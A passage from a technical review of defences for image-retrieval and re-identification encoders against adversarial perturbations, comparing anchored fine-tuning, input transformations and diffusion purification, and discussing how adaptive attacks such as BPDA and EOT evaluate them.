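Clean accuracy and robustness both change during training, so the final weights may not be the best ones to deploy. Every three epochs, Kira and colleagues measure clean R@1 on 2,000 validation queries. They then attack the same queries with ten PGD steps at 2/255 and at 4/255, and average the two R@1 values to get a robust score S. If C₀ is the released model's clean R@1 and C_e is the clean R@1 after epoch e, they deploy

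$$e^*=\arg\max_{e:\;C_0-C_e\le 5}S_e.$$

If no epoch satisfies the limit, the rule returns the released model unchanged. Anyone can apply the same rule to another defence if they choose the limit before seeing the results and don't use the test set to make the choice. With 2,000 queries, sampling error in R@1 can reach about one point, so a developer with a strict limit should use more queries or leave a margin below it.

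### Comparison with plain adversarial training

The baseline differs from ARAFT only in that it has no anchor and uses an ordinary hinge loss like the triplet loss instead of the soft rank.

After three epochs, the baseline had lost 9.5 points of clean R@1 on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 for ARAFT. None of the baseline's checkpoints were within the five-point limit, so the selection rule returned the undefended models. ARAFT's best checkpoints lost 4.6 and 4.7 points and reached robust scores of 47.3% on SuperVLAD and 55.3% on BoQ. The baseline overtook these scores only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points. Even with a ten-point limit, its robust scores reached only 21.7% and 28.7%.

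The result differs without the limit on accuracy loss. The next table gives mean R@1 in per cent over the four test sets, using each method's most robust checkpoint and a 100-step PGD-type attack.

| Model | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Released model | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
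| BoQ | Released model | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ | ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

ARAFT and plain adversarial training perform about equally at 2/255, but ARAFT keeps more than ten extra points of clean R@1. At 4/255, plain adversarial training leads by 9.2 points on SuperVLAD and 5.6 on BoQ. The gap can be much larger at 8/255, where R@1 across models and datasets ranges from 0.0% to 6.4% for ARAFT and from 0.4% to 31.0% for plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training is therefore still the better choice for a developer who expects strong attacks and can accept a large loss of clean accuracy.

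ARAFT's robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. On SuperVLAD, increasing the attack from 100 to 500 steps or adding restarts changed nothing, and a perturbation budget of about 32/255 reduced R@1 to zero. But Kira and colleagues did not try gradient-free attacks or attacks transferred from another model.

The baseline's failure to produce a usable checkpoint within the five-point limit on accuracy loss is not conclusive. Its search covered two learning rates but kept the rank-loss weight and training budget chosen for ARAFT. A smaller weight or budget might have produced a usable checkpoint, though probably a less robust one.

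### What each component contributes

Kira and colleagues tested the components on SuperVLAD. Protecting the closest positive instead of the hardest lowered the validation robust score from 47.3% to 42.1%. Two training runs of the same variant differed by at most 1.1 points, so variation between runs doesn't explain the drop. Protecting the hardest positive also gave better results at 4/255 on all four test sets, including 50.1% against 42.9% on Pitts30k, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points more.

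They removed the anchor only in a run that used the closest positive. That run reached a robust score of 50.8%, higher than ARAFT's, but lost 11.1 points of clean R@1 and had no checkpoint within the limit. The anchor therefore preserves clean accuracy but reduces robustness somewhat. In short trial runs, the robust score within the limit was 4.8% with an anchor weight of 0.1, 35.4% with a weight of 1 and 30.7% with a weight of 10.

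The run without an anchor also shows that the baseline could have been stronger. It scored 50.8% after losing 11.1 points of accuracy, while plain adversarial training exceeded 47.3% only after losing 14.3 points. The two runs differ in the choice of positive and in the ranking loss. The choice of positive is more likely to explain the gap, because the soft rank and the hinge loss scored the same when used with an anchor and the closest positive. Without an anchor, the hardest positive may move the encoder too far.

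Training the whole network was essential. When Kira and colleagues froze the first four or eight blocks of DINOv2, the robust score within the allowed loss of accuracy was at most 0.15%.

### Clean accuracy on unfamiliar data

The five-point limit applies only to the validation images, which come from Copenhagen and San Francisco. The table below gives the loss of clean R@1 on the test sets, in points. "Clean fine-tuning" means the same training without attacks. Kira and colleagues ran it only for SuperVLAD.

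| Model | Training | MSLS | Pitts30k | SPED | Nordland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Clean fine-tuning | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 9.4 | 1.6 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial | 22.7 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 34.9 |
| BoQ | ARAFT | 9.4 | 2.5 | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial | 21.9 | 5.8 | 29.3 | 41.0 |

The loss on MSLS is twice as large as on the validation set, even though MSLS contains the same kind of street images, only from other cities. On SPED and Nordland, where the season or the light changes between query and gallery, ARAFT loses 17 to 24 points. Most of this loss comes from training on attacked images, since SuperVLAD loses only 1.8 points on SPED and 6.5 on Nordland after clean fine-tuning.

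Robustness also suffers. At 4/255, SuperVLAD with ARAFT answers 50.1% of attacked queries correctly on Pitts30k but only 3.7% on Nordland. A developer should therefore check the accuracy limit on images from the place where the system will run. Because the anchor needs no labels, Kira and colleagues suggest also computing it on images from that place during training, but they have not tested this.

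### Where the anchor comes from

Researchers developed the anchor to make CLIP robust. The first method for doing this, TeCoA, trains CLIP's image encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs to the right class description. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses. TeCoA's training uses only ImageNet's class descriptions, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which doesn't control the length of the embeddings, and some systems built on CLIP depend on that length.

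Their alternative, FARE, drops the descriptions and minimises only

$$\max_{r\in\Gamma}\lVert\phi_\theta(x+r)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

which is ARAFT's third term with an attack that maximises this distance. FARE needs no labels, and its two epochs on ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation that training CLIP took. It also protects similarities in general. If embeddings have length one and fine-tuning moves an image's embedding by a distance δ, its cosine similarity to any fixed text changes by at most δ. In image-to-image search, both embeddings can move, so the change can reach 2δ.

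PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), keeps TeCoA's loss and adds guidance from the frozen model, applied to predictions rather than embeddings. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) shows that FARE penalises movement of the embedding equally in every direction, while matching predictions mainly penalises movement that changes the image's relative similarity to the candidate texts. Matching predictions therefore gives little protection to distinctions that those texts don't cover.

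LORE turns the preservation of clean embeddings into an explicit constraint. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, minimise FARE's loss subject to

$$\lVert\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2\le\rho\,\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where ρ sets how far the embedding of a clean image may move. A small additional network gives each image a penalty weight, which training raises when the image violates the constraint and lowers when it doesn't. They also tried a penalty with one fixed weight and found that it lost more clean accuracy for the same robustness.

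The constraint helps most with large training budgets, where FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in training. When Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 with a budget of 8/255, LORE reached 80.5% ImageNet accuracy on clean images and 21.8% under attack at the same budget, compared with 69.4% and 16.0% for FARE. Place-recognition models use the same kind of encoder, so the constraint would be worth testing in ARAFT. The checkpoint rule would still be needed, because ρ limits distances and not accuracy. With ρ = 0.1, the proven bound allows a cosine similarity to change by 0.63, which is enough to reorder a ranking.

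### Scores on image-text retrieval

Most results for these methods concern classification. The most useful retrieval comparison is from October 2026, when Cui and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with each method on captioned web images. They tested image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30k and COCO. Their attack changes only the images, using 20 PGD steps at 2/255 to lower each image's similarity to its own captions. Each cell gives R@1 in per cent, first for clean images and then for attacked ones.

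| Method | Flickr30k, image to text | Flickr30k, text to image | COCO, image to text | COCO, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 / 0.3 | 62.1 / 0.2 | 53.2 / 0.1 | 33.3 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 69.2 / 45.0 | 56.0 / 34.4 | 41.3 / 21.9 | 28.0 / 15.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 76.0 / 54.7 | 59.4 / 42.2 | 45.6 / 29.7 | 30.7 / 19.1 |
| FARE | 78.7 / 52.5 | 61.6 / 39.3 | 45.0 / 25.7 | 31.3 / 17.4 |
| QT-AFT | 80.6 / 55.1 | 64.5 / 44.8 | 46.1 / 28.1 | 34.3 / 20.2 |
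| TRAG | 81.1 / 58.7 | 65.8 / 46.7 | 49.2 / 31.0 | 35.8 / 21.6 |

QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), combines FARE's anchor with training on detailed captions. TRAG, Cui and colleagues' own method, adds an anchor to the ordinary image-text loss but penalises some directions more than others. To find the important directions, it slightly changes the words' input embeddings and records how the text encoder's output moves. The comparison does not include LORE.

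If a developer can accept a loss of five points of clean R@1 in image-to-text search, FARE, QT-AFT and TRAG all stay within that limit on Flickr30k, but only TRAG does on COCO. TeCoA has the lowest clean and robust R@1 of all the fine-tuned encoders, and this is also true when Cui and colleagues start from two other image-text models, CoCa and SigLIP. In text-to-image search, QT-AFT and TRAG beat the original CLIP even on clean images, probably because they also learn from captions, which FARE does not use.

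TRAG's choice of directions seems to matter less than its combination of an anchor with a task loss. In Cui and colleagues' classification tests, FARE averages 57.1% accuracy on clean images and 29.3% under attack. Adding a task loss to an anchor that treats all directions equally gives 58.7% and 34.4%, and full TRAG gives 59.6% and 35.1%. The FARE model was trained for fewer epochs, which may explain part of its lower scores. Still, the result supports ARAFT's design, which also combines a task loss with an anchor that treats all directions equally.

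The attack in the table does not target a particular wrong result, so a targeted attack could do more damage. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested targeted attacks on Flickr30k. At 2/255, the most successful one made the altered image the top result for 61.0% of the targeted texts with TeCoA and 63.1% with FARE. At 4/255, it succeeded about 80% of the time with either method.

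The training images matter too, because many robust CLIP encoders are fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) compared PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet with AdvFLYP, which trains on web images and their captions. Under attack at 1/255, PMG-AFT classified 39.4% of ImageNet images correctly and AdvFLYP 31.2%. On four datasets with other kinds of images, AdvFLYP was ahead by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Some of PMG-AFT's robustness was therefore specific to its training images, which makes ImageNet scores an unreliable guide for retrieval developers.

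All the methods in the table leave the text encoder unchanged, which an attacker can exploit. For FARE on Flickr30k, the average of R@1 and R@10 in image-to-text search is 87.8% without an attack. It falls to 68.7% when the attack alters the images, 53.2% when it changes one word in each caption, and 33.5% when it does both. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adversarially fine-tunes the text encoder as well, which makes text-to-image search more robust. But it trains the two encoders separately and does not test attacks that optimise image and text together.

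### Scores on image-to-image search

Anchored encoders can lose very little clean accuracy when the search only has to find the right type of image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests a filter that detects pornographic images by giving each query the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled photographs. The attack moves a query towards 16 images of the wrong type, with a budget of 8/255 and no access to the labelled collection.

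With the original CLIP encoder, the filter recognised 91.6% of unsafe images before the attack and 4.2% after it. With FARE, it recognised 92.2% before and 75.0% after, and with TeCoA, 79.0% before and 70.4% after. FARE also worked with DINO, an image encoder that cannot use TeCoA because it has no matching text encoder. With DINO, FARE raised accuracy on attacked unsafe images from 12.7% to 67.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

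These scores are much higher than those for place recognition at a smaller budget, but the task is much easier. The filter has only three labels, and any of hundreds of stored images would give the right answer. When the task is to find one particular street or person, a much smaller shift in the embedding can cause a wrong answer.

### Training only a projection

A developer who cannot fine-tune the encoder could leave it frozen and train a small network on its output. In *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, Paket and Baytaş (2024) attack a pretrained network once and use the resulting images to train a non-linear projection. This projection maps the embeddings into a more robust space. They report that it improves robustness on three standard datasets and preserves clean performance.

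This saves considerable computation. The attacked images never change, so the developer can embed them once and train only the projection. The system can then update the gallery by applying the projection to the stored embeddings, without processing the photographs again.

However, a projection cannot separate two different images if an attack has given them the same embedding. It can help only by ignoring the directions in which attacks move embeddings most easily, and only if the remaining directions still distinguish the items. ARAFT's near-zero robustness with only four blocks frozen suggests that a projection may not be enough for a large pretrained model.

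Generating the attacks only once is another weakness, shared by offline adversarial training, which gave almost no protection when Bouniot and colleagues attacked the retrained model directly. An attacker who knows about the projection can compute gradients through it and the frozen encoder together. A developer should try that attack before relying on the projection, and fine-tune the whole encoder if the attack succeeds.

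## Adding an input transformation and testing it against an informed attacker

Besides projecting the encoder's output, a developer can change its input, for example by shrinking and enlarging each photograph or compressing it, to damage the perturbation before the encoder processes the image. In 2021, Gong and colleagues reported that resizing raised the robust Rank-1 of adversarially trained re-ID models by 14 to 17 points, with no extra training. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can prepare for it, so the gain is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack used in the test also accounted for the resizing.

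### Where to put the transformation

The simplest choice is to transform only the queries, as Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021) do in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*. At search time, they shrink each Market-1501 query to 100 by 50 pixels and then enlarge it to the 384 by 128 that their model expects. The stored gallery embeddings stay valid, and the operator can switch the step off at any time. However, the system then compares slightly blurred queries with sharp gallery images, and an attacker who alters a gallery image avoids the transformation.

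Transforming the gallery as well removes both problems, but the developer has to embed the gallery again. The developer can also transform the training images so that the encoder adapts to the blur. With adversarial training, the developer then has to choose whether PGD alters each image before or after the transformation. If PGD comes first, the encoder trains on perturbed images that have passed through the transformation, as an informed attacker's images will.

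The reasoning behind these defences goes back to *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017). Changing a perturbation's structure may undo its effect. Cropping and rescaling move the perturbation, while JPEG compression and bit squeezing remove small variations in pixel values.

Adversarial training could then deal with what the filter leaves behind. If a filter reduces a perturbation from 8/255 to 2/255, an undefended encoder would still fail, since Kira and colleagues needed only 1/255 to bring the performance of place-recognition models to almost zero. An adversarially trained encoder should withstand much of the remaining perturbation. A filter that is nearly useless alone, like those Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compared, could therefore still help in front of an adversarially trained encoder, though they did not test that combination.

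### Circuitous scaling

Gong and colleagues' transformation, circuitous scaling, resizes the image four times:

1. Shrink it to 110 by 50 pixels.
2. Enlarge it to 220 by 100.
3. Shrink it to 110 by 50 again.
4. Enlarge it to 256 by 128, the model's input size.

Each resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. If an attack raises one pixel by 5 and lowers the next by 5, averaging the two cancels the change, but if it raises a whole patch by 5, the patch stays 5 too bright.

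Market-1501 photographs suit this treatment because they are only 128 by 64 pixels, and the model enlarges them before use. Shrinking the enlarged image to 110 by 50 leaves 5,500 pixels, about two thirds as many as in the original photograph but only about a sixth of the 32,768 that an attack on the enlarged image can alter. The resizing therefore removes far more of the fine noise than of the photograph, and clean accuracy hardly changes.

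Most of the benefit comes from resizing to the smallest size. Without adversarial training, Rank-1 under attack was 14.2% with no resizing, 15.9% after resizing once to 220 by 100, and 25.5% after resizing once to 110 by 50. The full sequence of resizings reached 31.4%, probably because each interpolation smooths the image further.

That test used Gong and colleagues' own local transformation attack (LTA). At every step, LTA copies the original photograph, turns a random rectangle of the copy grey, and pushes the attacked image's embedding away from the copy's. It targets the encoder's use of colour, but the perturbation is ordinary pixel noise.

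The next table gives Rank-1 and mAP in per cent on Market-1501, with a budget of 5/255 and 15 steps. All scores include re-ranking, which reorders the search results by whether images are among each other's nearest neighbours.

| Defence | Metric-IFGSM | SMA | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 / 13.0 | 17.6 / 20.0 | 14.2 / 16.1 |
| Adversarial training | 46.8 / 41.3 | 48.3 / 47.4 | 49.1 / 48.4 |
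| Adversarial training and scaling | 60.6 / 53.8 | 64.9 / 61.1 | 62.7 / 58.5 |
| Joint defence | 66.9 / 62.1 | 86.5 / 80.7 | 73.5 / 69.5 |

Adversarial training here means the offline method from Bai and colleagues, with a separate model for each attack. Scaling adds 13.6 to 16.6 percentage points to Rank-1 accuracy.

Gong and colleagues also combined scaling with GOAT, the online method, but tested it only under a transferred attack. They computed the perturbations on a ResNet-50 and used them against a DenseNet. Without re-ranking, Rank-1 was 19.8% for the undefended model, 67.8% for GOAT and 72.8% for GOAT with scaling. Scaling added five points, much less than in the table, but the attack and the target network also differ, so the training method may not be the reason for the smaller gain.

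### The joint defence

The defence in the last row of the table replaces adversarial training with colour changes to the training images. Gong and colleagues make a greyscale version of a photograph, then invert and blur a copy and blend it with the greyscale to make a sketch version. Channel fusion builds a new three-channel image from one or two of the photograph's colour channels and channels from the other versions. Another step replaces only a random rectangle of the photograph, so that the model adjusts to the variety gradually. Each kind of change affects 5% or 10% of the training images. The changes are meant to make the encoder depend less on colour and more on outlines. At search time, circuitous scaling is supposed to protect the outlines.

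An ablation separates the parts. It gives Rank-1 in per cent, again with re-ranking.

| Defence | Metric-IFGSM | SMA | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Channel fusion | 18.3 | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| All training changes | 31.7 | 58.4 | 25.2 |
| All training changes and scaling | 61.3 | 85.6 | 66.2 |

Under LTA, scaling adds 41 points to the specially trained encoder's score but only 17 to the ordinary one's, which fits the idea that a transformation works best when the encoder can handle whatever perturbation remains. The joint defence therefore depends heavily on scaling. Re-ranking also helps, raising the joint defence's score under Metric-IFGSM from 47.1% to 61.3%.

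The joint defence's scores differ by 0.9 to 7.3 points between the two tables, although the dataset, attacks and re-ranking are the same. Gong and colleagues don't explain the difference. Small gaps between methods in these tables are therefore not reliable.

The earlier work by Gong, Zeng and colleagues reports the largest gain from resizing. A transferred attack reduced a strong re-ID model's Rank-1 accuracy to 0.2%. Resizing the queries raised it to 63.5%, and adding greyscale and sketch training raised it to 90.9%. The perturbations were evidently very fragile, but the attacker had no reason to make them withstand resizing.

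### Whether the attacks took the scaling into account

Gong and colleagues describe the attacks in their main tables as white-box, but they don't state whether the gradients passed through the resizing. Several details suggest that they did not. To illustrate the defence, they resize a finished adversarial image, as if the attack had ignored the defence. They also treat an attacker who knows about the scaling as a separate case, and argue that varying the sizes at random, as in an older defence called random resizing and padding, would stop such an attacker. They report no experiment with random sizes.

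The adversarial-training scores raise a similar doubt. When Bouniot and colleagues attacked an offline-trained model directly, with the same budget and number of steps, its mAP under Metric-IFGSM was 2.57%, whereas Gong and colleagues report 41.3%. Re-ranking is unlikely to explain the gap, since it raised the undefended model's mAP under this attack only from 4.3% to 13.0%. Perhaps Gong and colleagues generated the attacked images using different weights, as Bai and colleagues did.

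Attacking through the scaling would have been easy. With linear interpolation, the four resizings together are a fixed linear map S. If z = S(x + r) is the image that reaches the encoder, the gradient of the attack loss L with respect to the perturbation is

$$\nabla_r L=S^{\top}\nabla_z L.$$

Standard deep-learning software computes this automatically. PGD then uses the budget on smoother patterns that survive the transformation instead of fine noise that would cancel out. Even at 110 by 50 pixels, the image has 16,500 colour values that the attacker can influence.

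The same formula gives some reassurance. Linear interpolation uses weights that are never negative and add up to one, so averaging cannot enlarge the biggest change:

$$\lVert Sr\rVert_\infty\le\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Apart from rounding, every perturbation that reaches the encoder is still within the training budget. An informed attacker can therefore do no more damage than one who skips the scaling and alters the blurred photograph directly. In the worst case, the combination is at least as robust as the adversarially trained encoder on blurred queries. How much more robust it is depends on how well smooth perturbations work, which Gong and colleagues' experiments don't show.

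### Computing gradients through rounding and randomness

Some transformations are harder to attack than resizing. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a random transformation has a different gradient each time it runs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to attack both, and its methods are now standard.

For steps without a useful gradient, they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation g on the image, but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when computing gradients. If the transformation changes the image only slightly, the replacement can be the identity:

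$$\nabla_x L\bigl(g(x)\bigr)\approx\nabla_z L(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In other words, the attacker computes the gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the untransformed one.

For random steps, they used Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The attacker samples n versions t₁, …, tₙ of the transformation at every PGD step and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[L(t(x))\bigr]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\bigl(t_i(x)\bigr).$$

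Averaging over the defence's random draws gives the attacker a perturbation that works for most draws instead of just one. If the defence fixes its random seed and the attacker knows the seed, the attacker doesn't need to average. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests a defence against an attacker who knows the seed, with up to 200 BPDA steps.

A defence that only makes the gradients useless is gradient masking. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an anti-aliasing step whose software operations block the attacker's gradient, and attributes to this a large increase in white-box robust accuracy. But an attacker can rewrite the code or use BPDA with the identity function, so the increase is weak evidence about whether damaging perturbations exist.

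BPDA can also give misleading results when its approximation is poor. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations before a classifier. The original evaluation of BaRT used gradients from small networks, each trained to imitate one transformation. The next table gives percentage accuracy under attack on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ε = 16/255.

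| Gradients in the attack | All transformations | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2 | 26.1 |

In the last column, the same defended classifier looks 65% or 26% robust depending on how the attacker computes gradients. The imitation networks did worse than the identity, partly because each of their output pixels depended only on input pixels up to ten positions away, so they could not imitate a crop. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend building random defences only from differentiable transformations, so that evaluators can use exact gradients.

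### Random resizing and padding

Random resizing and padding changes the image to a random size and adds a border of random width. It came second in a 2017 competition on adversarial robustness, but its designers had not tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the transformation. Athalye and colleagues later bypassed it with EOT.

Other researchers found the same weakness in related defences. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), random transformations seemed to protect models that label every pixel of an image, but the benefit disappeared when the attack averaged its gradients over ten random draws of the transformation. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated three randomised defences for classifiers, including random cropping and rescaling. So random resizing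 and padding is a poor precedent for Gong and colleagues' claim that random sizes would stop an informed attacker.

A standard EOT attack can be too weak to test a random transformation defence. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a set of random transformations to be as robust as possible, and the defended model had 89.0% clean accuracy on Imagenette. A standard EOT attack lowered this only to 70.8%, because the gradients varied too much between random draws of the transformations for the attack to make much progress. Their improved attack lowered it to 6.3%. It averages the classifier's outputs over the draws before computing the loss, and combines gradients from many earlier steps, but it still needs more than a thousand steps before its results level off. An evaluator testing a retrieval model could similarly average the embeddings over the draws before computing a distance.

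They also combined the random transformations with adversarial training, running the training attack through the transformations. These results are for classification, with ε = 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then on attacked images.

| Defence | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.3 / 37.1 | 81.9 / 45.3 |
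| Random transformations | 89.0 / 6.3 | 81.1 / 29.9 |
| Both | 88.8 / 8.7 | 80.7 / 41.3 |

The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone on both datasets, by 28 points on Imagenette and four on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the training attack. Ten PGD steps are usually enough to train an ordinary model, but even 50 steps of their new attack were too few to find strong perturbations through the random transformations, so the encoder trained on weak examples. A training attack of a thousand steps might work but would require too much computation.

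Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the scaling to models that are already adversarially trained. A developer who wants to use random resizing should probably do the same. Training through a fixed resizing is also practical, since its gradients are exact and don't vary from draw to draw.

Randomness may not be worth adding. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) replaced random defences with deterministic versions and found no loss of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defence relies on it in a principled way.

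Randomness can even help an attacker who is able to retry. If an altered photograph has a 20% chance of causing a wrong result on each search, ten searches with independent draws have an 89% chance of producing at least one wrong result. With a fixed transformation, repeating the search would give the same result. This matters for a public image search or a face login, where the attacker decides how often to submit the image.

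A system can reduce the variation by averaging over many draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should treat this average as the defended model and use enough draws to estimate it accurately before counting an attack as successful, since one unlucky draw can otherwise look like a successful attack. For retrieval, this means averaging the query's embeddings over several draws and searching with the result.

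### JPEG compression and other rounding

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. This removes faint patterns, including some that an attacker has added. *Shield* (2018) proposes using JPEG as one of several layers of defence rather than on its own.

Unlike resizing, rounding can enlarge a perturbation before it reaches the adversarially trained encoder. If a filter reduces each colour to eight levels, the levels are about 36 apart, so a pixel value of 90 becomes 73, but a value of 92 becomes 109. An attacker who changes the pixel by 2 therefore changes the encoder's input by 36, although its training may have covered changes of only up to 8. JPEG can do the same to a whole wave pattern. The guarantee for linear resizing therefore doesn't apply to rounding, and an informed attacker could in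 principle make the combination less robust than the encoder alone.

The best remedy is probably to run the training attack through the compression, using a smooth approximation of JPEG to compute the gradients, so that the encoder trains on the enlarged changes. Sitawarin and colleagues used such approximations for the lossy compression in their set of transformations.

There is little direct evidence on combining adversarial training with input transformations for retrieval. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) tests the defences separately, using 8/255 perturbations transferred from a different model. Under the strongest attack, mAP was 39.0% for an adversarially trained model, 27.8% with JPEG compression and 26.6% with a randomisation defence, against 22.0% in a comparable test without a defence. JPEG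 compression added only about six points, and the attack still succeeded most of the time even though it was made without knowledge of the compression.

### Diffusion purification

Purification replaces the image with a newly generated one. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model trained to turn noisy images into clean ones then removes the noise in many small steps. More noise masks the perturbation better but also erases details that distinguish one person from another.

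Early results with learned purifiers on face embeddings looked promising. *FaceGuard* (2020) reports that, under one attack, a purifier raised the share of same-person image pairs that a face recognition system accepted from 34.27% to 77.46%. The acceptance threshold was one that wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs showing different people.

*Iterative Window Mean Filter* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test to retrieval with an informed attacker. It defends InsightFace, an encoder that turns a face into an embedding of 512 numbers. The system accepts a photograph if its embedding is similar enough to the stored one, and the attacker tries to pass as someone else. The paper's own defence, IWMF-Diff, also blurs small random patches of the image before purification. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or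 about 7.7/255.

| Attack | DiffPure | IWMF-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| EOT attack | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Adaptive attack | 99.4 | 77.4 |
| Adaptive attack, defence without randomness | 98.8 | 92.0 |

DiffPure goes from stopping 95% of attacks to stopping almost none under a simple adaptive attack. At each step, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the gradient at the purified image and applies it to the unpurified one. This is BPDA with the identity as the backward approximation, using one random draw per step for up to 1,000 steps. The EOT attack ran for only 40 steps, which may be why it did much worse. Randomness made little difference to DiffPure but helped IWMF-Diff.

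Even the 5.0% overstates what purification does for a ranking. Wang, Sun and colleagues raised the system's similarity threshold from 0.613 to 0.712 for DiffPure. At the original threshold, the ordinary attack succeeded 69.4% of the time. They conclude that most of DiffPure's apparent protection came from the stricter threshold. A retrieval system that returns the nearest images has no threshold to raise. Wang, Sun and colleagues did not test purification together with an adversarially trained encoder.

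#### Evaluations with exact gradients

Most other evidence on purification concerns classification. *DiffAttack* (2023) says earlier attacks failed against diffusion purifiers because gradients vanish or explode over many steps, computing them takes a lot of memory, and the purifiers are random. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls the existing evaluations of DiffPure questionable because they relied on weak adaptive attacks.

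Recent evaluations compute the gradients more carefully. *NADD* (2026) uses a purifier with 38 steps, few enough to compute the full gradient, and averages over 20 draws. When the full gradient would take too much memory, it attacks using a version of the purifier with fewer, longer steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute exact gradients with less memory, and notes that purification is particularly vulnerable once the attacker has accurate gradients.

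Such tests are still difficult to run. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that computed gradients through a simpler network in place of the purifier failed, probably because that network did not reproduce the variation in the purifier's outputs. An attack that computed gradients through all nine steps of a weaker purifier succeeded, but running it on 64 initially correctly classified images took two days on two large graphics cards.

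*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), which tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, shows how to check whether an attack is strong enough. The attack uses exact gradients for everything except JPEG, where it uses BPDA, and averages over the purifiers' random draws. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second purifier had clearly stopped too early.

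The same evaluation raises the budget to 128/255 to check for gradient masking. At that budget, an attacker can turn any image almost uniformly grey, so accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing. It fell to 30% and 35% for the two purifiers, measured on only ten pages. If guessing would give much lower accuracy, the attack is still missing successful perturbations.

#### Purification and adversarial training together

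Researchers who work on purification usually treat adversarial training as a competing defence. *NADD*, for example, compares its purifier with adversarially trained classifiers. As a result, there is little evidence on combining the two, and none of the retrieval experiments above tests the combination.

Adding an input transformation may reduce robustness. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a "robustness degradation" effect in classification, in which a learned preprocessing network makes the model behind it less robust to white-box attacks. The attacker can target the preprocessing network so that its output contains more noise than the attack added. An adversarially trained encoder would then receive changes beyond its training budget, as with rounding. To address this, the paper proposes keeping the classifier fixed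 and training the preprocessing network on attacks against the whole system.

### Running an informed attack on a retrieval model

A developer can test a combined defence by putting the transformation inside the attack loss. For SMA, with random versions t₁, …, tₙ of the transformation, the attacker maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\bigl(\phi(t_i(x+r)),\,\phi(x)\bigr),\qquad \lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

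The budget applies to the photograph the user submits, before any resizing or compression. If the system also transforms clean images, φ(x) should be the embedding it would compute for x. FNA needs the same change, with the transformation applied to the attacked image and the reference embeddings taken from the gallery as the system stores it.

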